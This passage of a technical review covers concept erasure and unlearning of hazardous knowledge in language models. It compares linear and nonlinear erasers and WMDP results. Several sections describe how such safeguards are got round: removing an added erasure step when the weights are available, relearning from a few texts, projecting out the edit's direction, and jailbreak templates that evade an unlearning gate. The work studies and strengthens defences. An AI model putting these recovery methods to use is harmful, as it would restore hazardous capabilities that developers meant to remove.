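| Opposite directions, fixed encoder | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Learned directions, then fixed encoder | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Extra trainable layer before the output | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Smooth output function in place of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

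When an extra trainable layer followed the encoder, which produces the four numbers, suppression also changed what reached the output, and the old bias no longer fitted. With a smooth output function, suppression made the outputs about twenty times smaller but hardly changed their order, so B remained detectable without repair.

Restoring the bias failed to recover B when the encoder could also learn at full speed during suppression, giving an AUROC of 0.501. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931, but adding a little noise to the activation reduced this to 0.502, so only a faint trace of B remained.

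In a follow-up experiment, B's direction shrank to 0.0025 even when training used only the other 15 outputs and did not suppress B's own. The direction stayed at 0.2 when B was absent from every training input. Because B was independent of the other features, its presence in the shared activation only added noise to their reconstruction, and training reduced that noise by shrinking B's direction.

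In the networks that Fel and colleagues studied, where the concept helped predict the label, training rebuilt it instead. Whether further training restores or weakens a suppressed feature therefore depends on whether the feature helps or hurts performance on the new data.

### From small networks to a finished language model

None of these experiments places a fixed eraser in a finished language model, and their conclusions apply to that case only in part.

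The argument about products carries over most directly, because it requires only that a nonlinear layer before the eraser combines the erased concept with other features. Many current language models use layers that multiply pairs of weighted sums, so they can form products more directly than a ReLU neuron can. In *MANCE*, nonlinear probes recovered concepts from language models after LEACE. This is consistent with the argument, but the results do not identify the form in which the information survived.

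It is less clear whether later layers would decode the product without further training. In the five-seed experiment, a nonlinear probe could explain 90 to 93 per cent of the concept's variance immediately after the first erasure. Yet for the first few hundred steps, accuracy after a fresh erasure stayed close to what was possible without the concept, because the later block had not yet learned to use the remaining information. A model whose weights no longer change might stay in this state, and the eraser would then affect its behaviour even though a nonlinear probe could still find the concept.

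A model might recover conjunctive knowledge without further training if the component features remain in the activation and a later layer already has weights that combine them. For example, an eraser could remove the direction for Michael Jordan's sport at one layer, and a later layer could look up the sport again from "Michael" and "Jordan". These experiments provide no evidence on how often language models repeat a lookup in this way.

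The AND-clause results apply least well to a fixed eraser such as LEACE, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can skip the erasing step and get the original model back without any training. Gradient ascent and task vectors do change the weights slightly, and it takes further training to reverse the change.

Re-encoding is more of a concern when the eraser stays in place during further training. A company might continue to train its own edited model, or let customers fine-tune it without access to the weights. If using the erased concept lowers the loss on the new data, the layers before the eraser will tend to encode it along another direction. The company could refit the eraser after each round of training, but after frequent refitting, a linear probe might fail to detect the concept even though the model still used it in a nonlinear form.

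## Hazardous knowledge after activation edits and relearning

The researchers who studied small networks had built the concept themselves and knew its value for every input. Hazardous knowledge in a language model doesn't come with such values, so a developer has to choose how to label the training texts before fitting an eraser.

### Choosing a label

The topic is the easiest label to collect, since WMDP comes with collections of hazardous and harmless text, but erasing it can leave every answer intact. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on text about a hazardous topic and 0 on other text. The second is 1 or −1 on hazardous text, depending on which of two answers is correct, and 0 on other text. If the two answers are equally common, the second number averages zero in both groups. LEACE then deletes the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so a linear probe can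 still recover every answer.

LEACE also deletes only one dimension for a two-valued label, while the biology part of WMDP alone has 1,273 questions. Accuracy might still fall if later layers use the topic to look up the right facts, but LEACE does not guarantee that it will.

A developer could instead label pairs of questions and proposed answers as correct or incorrect. But a model may represent correctness in much the same way on every subject, so erasing it could also make the model less truthful on harmless subjects. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. They then retrained Zephyr-7B to shift its activations on hazardous text against the probe's direction, while keeping those on ordinary text the same. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 32.9 per cent, but the score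 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also fell, from 55.0 to 40.0. This edit is much stronger than a projection, because it aims to subtract 50 times the component along the probe's direction, whereas a projection subtracts it once. LEACE might therefore harm truthfulness less, but it might also lower WMDP accuracy less.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, use a narrower contrast by matching each hazardous prompt with a benign one on the same topic, with similar wording and length. The difference between the two activations therefore contains less information about the topic. They swap activations between the prompts and record how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes, to find where in the network this difference matters. The paired prompts still ask about different things, so a direction that separates them may encode the kind of question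 more than the answer.

A single direction may suit targets such as toxic language better, because "toxic" describes a whole text, whereas hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained probes for toxic language at several layers, then trained four models to have no component along the probes' directions on toxic text. Toxicity fell by 6 to 24 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for an objective like RMU's. For hazardous knowledge they kept RMU's method of pushing activations towards a random direction, so their results do not show how a probe's direction would perform on WMDP.

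None of these labels distinguishes a combination of features from the individual features in it. Making that distinction would also require texts in the fitting data that contain each feature on its own.

### Projections on WMDP

A search for published tests of LEACE or INLP on WMDP found none. The closest relative it turned up is LOCUS, the method that Das and Roy propose. LOCUS takes the differences between matched prompts and finds the few directions along which they vary most. It then removes these directions from the input of selected weight matrices, replacing each matrix W with

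W(I − λQQᵀ),

where the columns of Q are the directions to delete and λ is a strength between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 this is a full projection. Afterwards, LOCUS trains a small share of the weights to perform worse on hazardous questions.

On Qwen3-8B, the full method lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent, the best result but still 14 points above guessing. The model kept 95.8 per cent of its performance on general tests, compared with 87.4 per cent after gradient ascent to a similar WMDP score. WMDP accuracy was about 52 per cent after deleting one direction, 41 after deleting eight and 40 after deleting sixteen. The knowledge WMDP measures therefore does not seem to depend on a single direction, although the extra training makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from the projection.

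Before projecting, LOCUS removes from the hazardous subspace Q any overlap with directions that matter for general tasks. The overlap was 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so roughly a fifth to a third of the hazardous subspace is left in place. This protects useful knowledge, but it would also protect the features that make up a hazardous combination if general tasks use them too.

In INLP, the null space is the space in which a classifier can no longer detect the concept. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a null space to protect retained knowledge. The method inserts a small trainable matrix after some layers and lets it change activations only along directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The paper's algebra implies that no edit of this kind can change the activations of hazardous text that uses only directions ordinary text also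 uses. Conjunctive knowledge with common ingredients comes close to this case at layers where the network has not yet computed the combination.

### Changing sparse-autoencoder features

Directions can also be chosen with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features without labels. A developer can then pick the relevant ones. If a feature has strength f and direction v, setting it to zero changes the activation h to h − fv. Projecting out v would instead give h − (v·h)v, which also removes anything other features contribute along v.

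*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested such edits on two small Gemma models. In one example, the researchers edited a gemma-2b-it feature for natural selection and adaptation, then tested the model on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. When they set the feature to about −20 wherever it was active, the model gave a wrong answer a similarly high probability. The feature's highest value on WMDP text was 10.9, so the successful edit pushed the activation further in the negative direction than the feature had moved it in the positive direction on that text.

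This example tests only one feature on one question, and zeroing many features at once might have had a larger effect. Still, it suggests that deleting a topic feature can leave the answer intact, as in the calculation with two numbers. Setting the feature to a negative value instead adds a new signal that disrupts later layers.

As a control, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology features as triggers but pushed activations along randomly chosen features instead. This lowered WMDP accuracy just as well in gemma-2b-it, so a large disturbance in almost any direction may be enough in that model. It worked much less well in gemma-2-2b-it, so the particular directions mattered there.

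Farrell and colleagues could match RMU's reduction in WMDP accuracy by editing 10 to 50 features at once, but this did more damage to accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Later work reduced the damage by making the edit conditional on the prompt. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, count the share of tokens on which any of the chosen features is active, and intervene only if this share is higher than in about 95 per cent of ordinary texts. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, got their lowest WMDP score when they set a feature associated with refusing requests, rather than the biology features themselves, to a large negative value whenever a biology feature was active enough.

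### Gated redirection

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, edit activations without an autoencoder. They sort the hazardous texts into clusters by meaning and store each cluster's average activation. A separate small language model compares each prompt with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the main model runs unchanged. Otherwise, the method combines the averages of the matching clusters, removes the part they share with ordinary text, and rotates the main model's activation away from the result without changing the activation's length.

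The table compares these edits with RMU on the same model. The first two rows come from Muhamed and colleagues, who kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options, so the scores start at 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

| Edit | Model and WMDP subject | WMDP before | WMDP after | WMDP after RMU | MMLU before | MMLU after |
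|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative features, every prompt | gemma-2-2b-it, biology | 100 | 59.2 | 50.0 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Negative features, flagged prompts | gemma-2-2b-it, biology | 100 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Refusal feature, biology trigger | gemma-2-2b, biology | 58.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| Gated redirection | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 43.10 | 26.47 | 28.20 | 58.90 | 58.05 |

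The last three edits bring WMDP accuracy close to chance. The MMLU scores for the Gemma models may overstate how much general knowledge the models kept, because the questions cover only history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The scores do not measure how much legitimate biology the edits removed, and RMU did the most damage in subjects close to the hazard, such as virology.

All four edits disrupt the model's computation when they detect the hazardous topic, so they resemble a filter more than an eraser. If an edit fails to detect the topic, the model answers as before. On a separate benchmark about fictional authors, Turani and colleagues found that wrapping questions in known jailbreak templates lowered the share that triggered the gate from 86 to 74 per cent. A person who asked about harmless ingredients one at a time might not trigger it, though the WMDP scores do not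 measure this.

Pushing an activation too far can also leave evidence of which texts a model was meant to forget. On the same benchmark, Turani and colleagues tried to tell forgotten texts from texts the model had never seen. Before the edit, the ranking score was close to 1, where 0.5 is chance. After it, four of five tests scored about 0.25. Reversing the ranking would raise this to about 0.75, so those tests could still identify the forgotten texts better than chance.

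### Access to the weights

Farrell and colleagues point out that their edit leaves the original knowledge in the weights. Khoriaty and colleagues say anyone with the weights can trivially remove the added step, and Turani and colleagues say the same of their stored vectors. LEACE and INLP have the same weakness when they run as an extra step between layers.

A developer can hide the projection by merging it into the weights. If the matrix W multiplies the activation x, and P is the projection, then W(Px) = (WP)x, so the developer can store WP in place of W. Nobody can calculate W from WP alone, because WP no longer contains W's response to the deleted directions. Someone without a copy of the original model would have to restore that response by training.

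However, the layers before the projection still write the deleted directions into x. Training changes a matrix in proportion to its input, so WP can learn to read those directions again, and a network with a merged projection can reuse its old encoding of the concept. The fixed projection in the previous section's networks blocked the gradient along the deleted directions, which forced the network to encode the concept elsewhere. If the merged projection deleted eight directions, the missing part of the matrix has a rank of at most eight, which is small for a matrix with thousands of rows and columns.

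A merged projection also affects only the matrices it is merged into. Any other part of the network that uses the same activation still receives the deleted directions. In Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy attribute about 58 per cent of the measured effect on hazardous answers to the top fifth of the components, which leaves a substantial share to the other components.

A company that hosts a model can keep the added step in place while customers fine-tune it. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by training gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP biology questions. With their edit active during training, accuracy stayed near guessing for about six passes through the data and then rose slowly. The accuracy of an RMU model without the edit rose quickly. Because the training data contained the test questions, the model could have learned the answers from scratch, so these scores don't show how much of the gain was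 recovered knowledge.

### Relearning after RMU and similar edits

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by dividing the facts into two groups that reveal nothing about each other. They unlearn both groups, retrain on one and test on the other. If accuracy rises on the second group, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods regained more than 88 per cent in Deeb and Roger's study. In another early demonstration, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks could bring knowledge back.

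Dang and colleagues repeated Łucki and colleagues' tests on new variants of RMU in Zephyr-7B. The table shows two of them. One trains the model to add a random direction to its activations on hazardous text, roughly as RMU does. The other is the edit that pushes against the direction for true answers. All the recovery data came from biology.

| Access and data | Random direction: biology | Random direction: cyber | Truth direction: biology | Truth direction: cyber |
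|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 43.3 | 63.9 | 43.3 |
| Edited model | 26.8 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| Optimised prompts, five questions | 30.1 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 28.1 |
| Further training, five texts | 59.0 | 33.6 | 63.8 | 38.6 |
| Deleting selected weights, 128 texts | 57.2 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| Editing activations by comparison with the original model | 62.8 | 41.2 | 54.4 | 39.8 |

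After the random-direction edit, training on five texts restored 87 per cent of the lost accuracy in biology and 46 per cent in cybersecurity, a subject the texts did not cover. Five texts can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have survived the edit. The recovery in cybersecurity suggests that the edit suppressed both subjects through a shared mechanism, and that training on either one can weaken it.

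Small amounts of training did not always restore the knowledge. When Dang and colleagues made the model add the direction for true answers, training on five texts left biology accuracy at 25.3 per cent, and MMLU accuracy fell from 54.9 to 47.4. Comparison with the original model still restored biology accuracy to 62.8 per cent. That test is useful for detecting surviving knowledge, but it doesn't represent a realistic danger, since anyone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the edited one.

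One can compare the edited model's activations with the original's, find the direction in which they differ, and project it out. Farrell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing a single direction from an RMU model recovered a significant part of its knowledge. Projection can partly undo RMU because RMU hides knowledge in part by adding a large, consistent signal to the activations on hazardous text.

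Other tests of RMU also found that models can regain lost knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 28 percentage points from near chance. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), an RMU-edited Llama-3.2-3B regained some of its lost knowledge even after benign fine-tuning. A further training stage reduced this recovery but did not fully prevent it.

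### Why relearning is fast

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on how activations vary. They collected Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the texts it was meant to forget and found the principal components of these activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

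Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed these changes, often by more than 90 per cent, but reversed much less of the change in the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from a simplified, linear model of training, in which the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T).

Here σₖ² is the variance along component k, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, relearning will have reversed only about 2 per cent of the change along the low-variance component by the time it has reversed 90 per cent along the high-variance one.

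The dominant components are also common to many texts, so training on some facts can restore these components for other facts. Similarly, in the AND-clause networks, training on other clauses restored an erased clause more easily when those clauses shared variables with it.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the leading components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The loss then creates little pressure to change the dominant components. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains a layer's feed-forward outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

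The recovery test used Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on 80 per cent of the forgotten data and tests it on the other 20 per cent. The original model scored 57.6 per cent in cybersecurity and 64.0 per cent in biology.

| Edit | Cyber after edit | Cyber after relearning | Biology after edit | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
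| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With RMU alone, relearning restored about 90 per cent of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity and 62 per cent in biology. Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning by only about a point in each subject, so avoiding the dominant components in the loss is not enough by itself. Combining MCU with CIR produced larger reductions. The best combination kept biology accuracy close to guessing after relearning, and its MMLU accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent originally.

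A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. With MLP Breaking and CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed either the leading components, the same number of middle components, or random directions from the loss. In cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6, 36.9 and 37.6 per cent respectively. These final scores, which differ by 5 to 6 points, are a fairer measure of the benefit than the rise during relearning, which the paper emphasises. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points for the leading components and by more than 17 for the alternatives, but the alternatives started from below 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A model that scores this low has probably learned to avoid correct answers, and part of its later rise may only come from ceasing to avoid them.

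The result depends on the details of the method. In biology, leaving out the average direction raised accuracy after relearning from 26.4 to 35.4 per cent, which is worse than not using MCU. The experiments tested only resistance to relearning, so MCU might still fail against optimised prompts or other kinds of access.

### From RMU to projections

RMU and its variants change weights by training, so their results apply only indirectly to linear erasure. Those results are irrelevant to an eraser that runs as a separate step, because anyone with the weights can remove that step without any relearning.

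RMU and a merged projection both leave most of the model's weights alone, including many that may store the hazardous facts. The recovery from training on five texts shows that such facts can survive when a model's score is near chance, and there is no reason to expect a merged projection to differ. Even if the facts survive equally well, recovery could be slower after a projection, because training has to rebuild the response that the projection removed, whereas RMU adds a signal that training can switch off.

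Under the minor-components explanation, relearning may still be fast after a projection. The topic of a text probably affects most of its tokens, so the difference between hazardous and ordinary text may lie largely along dominant components. A projection fitted to the topic would then delete the directions that relearning restores first. This is an extrapolation, because Xiao and colleagues studied edits made by training.

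LOCUS provides the most direct evidence, since it merges a projection into the weights before its extra training. Das and Roy took models edited with several methods, each starting at about 40 per cent accuracy on WMDP, and trained them briefly on hazardous material. All of them regained accuracy. The LOCUS model recovered more slowly than those that recovered most strongly, but its accuracy still rose substantially. Das and Roy conclude that LOCUS delays recovery but does not prevent it.

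## Nonlinear erasure methods and their costs

A linear eraser leaves information that later layers or further training can turn back into the concept. Nonlinear guardedness would rule this out, because it requires that no predictor, however complex, can gain any information about the concept from the activations. If the activations at every token meet this condition, later layers cannot recover the concept, because they have no other information about the prompt.

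Several groups have built erasers that try to meet this condition fully or partly. Some equalise only the class covariances, while others try to make the classes' whole distributions identical.

### Equal class covariances

After LEACE, the classes have the same mean but may still spread differently around it. Quirke and Belrose derived quadratic LEACE, or QLEACE, which gives them the same covariance as well. A reader that can multiply pairs of numbers then does no better than a constant guess. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class:

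Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m̄,

where mᵢ is the mean of class i, m̄ is the overall mean, and the matrix Aᵢ stretches or squeezes the class until its covariance matches a shared target. The target comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, and it keeps the average squared change as small as possible. If activations are single numbers, the target standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations.

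Using a separate map for each class can add information about the label. Suppose two classes are equally common. The first takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, so its standard deviation is 1. The second is 0 three times out of four and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The target standard deviation is 0.75, so QLEACE moves the first class to ±0.75 and the second to 0 and ±1.5. The means and variances now match, but the classes have no values in common. Before the edit, a value of 1 could come from either class, and the activation carried 0.55 bits of information about the label, compared with the full 1 bit after the edit.

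QLEACE also requires an activation's class label to determine which map to apply. A developer has labels for the training data but not for a new prompt, so a deployed version would first have to detect the concept.

The approximate version, ALF-QLEACE, applies the same map to every activation. It starts with LEACE, then repeatedly finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average and deletes the direction of greatest difference. Because the map is the same for every activation, it cannot add information about the label, but it leaves some covariance differences in place.

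*MANCE* tested a similar edit, deleting two covariance directions after LEACE, and the result depended heavily on the concept. Afterwards, a nonlinear probe barely beat guessing on sycophancy, but it still beat guessing by 14.8 percentage points on gender and 11.5 on safety. Deleting three or more directions did not reduce these margins and began to damage other concepts.

### Training networks on erased images

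Quirke and Belrose also tested these quadratic erasers on the three image datasets where LEACE had slowed learning, to see whether quadratic erasure would slow it further.

The main measure was prequential description length, the total number of bits needed to send the labels, in batches, to someone who already has the images. Sender and receiver train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. The total equals the area under the curve of the network's loss against the number of training examples. If the loss is 3 bits per label for the first 1,000 images, 2 for the next 1,000 and 1 for the last 1,000, the description length is 6,000 bits. Without any predictions, sending the labels of ten equally common classes would take about 3.3 bits each, or almost 10,000 in all. Unlike the final loss, which measures only how well the network does with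 all the data, the description length also reflects how quickly it learned.

QLEACE generally slowed learning in simple feedforward networks more than LEACE did. Two more advanced image networks, Swin Transformer V2 and ConvNeXt V2, also learned slowly from QLEACE images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to the label information that the class-specific maps add.

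ALF-QLEACE cannot backfire in this way. Neither can a method that adjusts the images directly by gradient-based optimisation until the classes' means and covariances nearly match. But convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, learned faster from these images than from images edited with LEACE, even though the edits removed more information about the label. The edits apparently acted as data augmentation, which varies training images to help a network generalise. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

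### Kernel methods, IGBP and KRaM

Kernel methods replace the activation with a longer list of values computed from it, such as products of its entries, and apply linear erasure to that list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that this protects only against linear readers of the list. In the XOR example, linear erasure would delete the product ab from the list, but a reader could still recover it by multiplying a and b.

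Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) extends the idea of INLP to curved boundaries. It trains a nonlinear probe f, whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other, and moves each activation towards the boundary where the output is zero. The basic step is

x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the probe's output rises fastest. IGBP then trains a new probe and repeats. In the *MANCE* tests, a newly trained nonlinear probe still beat the majority guess by about 9.5 points on average after IGBP, compared with about 14 after INLP.

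KRaM (kernelized rate-distortion maximization) and its predecessor FaRM train a neural network to spread out the activations within each class. Their training objective comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe data to a given precision. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that both methods learn invertible functions, while erasure has to be irreversible. They also warn that a nonlinear map may damage unrelated information.

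Other tests support the second concern. In the synthetic experiments of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but squeezed the activations into a small region and removed much of their other information. When Akbari and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-2's activations on the biographies, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell nearly to chance.

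### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger propose LEOPARD, a single orthogonal projection that aims to make the distributions of the classes identical. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of dimensions to keep, r, and start with a matrix U that has r columns.
2. Multiply the training activations by UUᵀ and measure how much the classes still differ.
3. Adjust U by gradient descent to reduce the difference. A penalty, ‖UᵀU − I‖², keeps its columns close to perpendicular and of length one.
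4. After training, replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

The measure in step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy. It adds the average similarity between activations in the first class to the same average for the second class, then subtracts twice the average similarity between activations from different classes. The similarity of x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance at which two activations count as close. With this choice, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Small differences in the means can remain after training, so a second version applies LEACE first.

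The tests used stored vectors for words, biographies and tweets, with gender or dialect as the concept to erase. A developer can adjust r to erase the concept more completely, but this gives up more dimensions.

When the activation is (a, b), this kind of projection can erase XOR by keeping a and deleting b. In both classes, a equals 1 in half the cases, so it doesn't reveal whether the features match. This linear edit therefore prevents any classifier, including a nonlinear one, from recovering XOR, but it also removes b, whereas LEACE leaves the activation unchanged.

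AND is much harder to erase. Both features are present only at (1, 1), which a projection maps to a single point. For the classes to match, the other three inputs would all have to map to that same point. The only projection that does this deletes both numbers, which removes all information about a and b.

### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. It measures the dependence between activations and labels with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

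HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K holds the pairwise similarities of n activations, L holds those of their labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is high when similar activations tend to have the same label. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when activation and label are independent.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a network to turn the current activations into new ones that have low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original activations, as well as with labels for a useful task if the developer has them. The second finds smooth functions of the new activations that correlate with the original activations and any task labels but have zero covariance with the concept. The strongest of these functions become the input to the next round.

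After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines to predict the concept, and used the highest score. On BERT's activations of the biographies, gender accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to about what always guessing the majority gender would achieve. The best earlier method left accuracy 8 points above that level on standard BERT activations and 14 points above it when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions.

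The loss of useful information depends on how strongly the concept correlates with the task, as it did for INLP. In one experiment, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting a tweet's dialect to 55 per cent. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent when the dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, but from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent when one dialect made up 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones.

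How much useful information is lost during erasure also depends on the model. With profession labels available during erasure, Obliviator removed gender from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, much less than in BERT. Gender and profession are apparently more separate in the more capable model's activations.

*MANCE* points out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation. This is a practical drawback inside a language model, because the next layer cannot take such an output directly as input.

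### MANCE++

MANCE++ makes many small changes to each activation and tries to keep the result similar to activations that the model produces naturally. The idea is that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that edits which leave this region damage other concepts. The method has five steps:

1. Apply LEACE, then delete the two directions in which the class covariances differ most.
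2. Train a neural-network probe to predict the concept, and calculate the direction in which each activation would have to move to change the prediction fastest.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the original activations, and the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, with more weight on those where the neighbours vary more.
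5. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance from the neighbours.

Steps 2 to 5 run for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight rounds.

*MANCE* tested this in 39 settings with language models (13 models and three concepts) and 80 with images of faces. The table covers the language models. Leakage is how many percentage points more accurate a new neural-network probe is than always guessing the most common class. It is averaged over the settings in which a method stayed within a damage limit, which is the largest permitted fall in accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender. "At chance" counts how many of the settings within the limit had leakage of at most half a point.

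| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without steps 3 and 4 | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The version without steps 3 and 4 moves all activations along the probe's direction with the same step size, regardless of where they end up. It often exceeded the limit and left more leakage, which supports staying close to natural activations.

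Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to erase because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models with the 1-point limit and in 12 with the 5-point limit. In some image tests, the control concepts were the five attributes most correlated with the erased one, such as lipstick and heavy make-up for "male". In these tests, MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point limit for only 19 of 40 attributes and reached chance for 15.

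These figures are somewhat optimistic for the methods that work in rounds, because the paper reports the round with the lowest leakage within the limit, apparently selected using the same test examples that supply the reported score. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows Obliviator staying within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings, not 39.

### When perfect erasure is possible

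Complete erasure is always possible in principle, since an eraser can replace every activation with noise. The earlier bound, H(X | A), limits how much other information can survive erasure, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also works out when an eraser can reach this bound. The theory assumes a finite set of possible activations, each belonging to only one class.

A deterministic edit reaches the limit only if every class has the same number of possible activations and the same set of probabilities. The eraser then pairs up activations from different classes and moves each pair to a common point.

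The paper illustrates the difference from LEACE with two classes of two points each. In illustrative numbers, the first class is at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the second is at (−2, −1) and (2, −1). LEACE deletes the second coordinate, leaving the first class at ±1 and the second at ±2. The means match, but distance from zero still identifies the class. A perfect eraser would also move −2 to −1 and 2 to 1. The edited activation would then show only whether the original was on the left or the right, which is one bit of information and exactly equals the limit.

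When the activation is (a, b), XOR meets the condition because each class has two equally likely points. Keeping only a retains one bit, which is the limit. AND does not meet the condition because one class has one point and the other has three. Any deterministic edit that erases AND must therefore merge all four points, as a projection must.

When the classes do not match, the paper's method moves activations at random, with probabilities chosen to preserve as much information as possible. The random replacement of (1, 1) described earlier is an edit of this kind, and it reaches the limit for AND. A deterministic edit could replace the random numbers with some of the many other ways real activations vary, but it would lose the information that variation carries.

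The theory requires the probability of every possible activation, which the researchers had to estimate from samples for real data. They erased gender from word vectors and religion from GPT-4's text embeddings, which have 3,072 numbers each. Their method leaked less information about the erased concept than the alternatives at a similar cost, but the theory's guarantee does not hold for estimated probabilities. The eraser must also treat each class differently, so it has to infer the class from the activation.

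### Reconstructing the activation from a concept-free code

A method from October 2026 avoids estimating probabilities. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns the activation X into a code Z, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct X from Z and the concept label C. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, C),

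where λ sets the weight on independence. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it. The code does need to contain everything else, or the reconstruction will fail.

The mathematics makes this precise. If a deterministic code is independent of the concept, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the activation when both the code and the label are known. If reconstruction is perfect, this term is zero, and the code preserves as much information as perfect erasure theoretically allows.

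This guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and a code that is independent of the label in the whole population, not just in the training sample. Training may achieve neither. The theory also assumes that the activation is built from the label and other information U, that U is independent of the label, and that each combination of the two produces a different activation.

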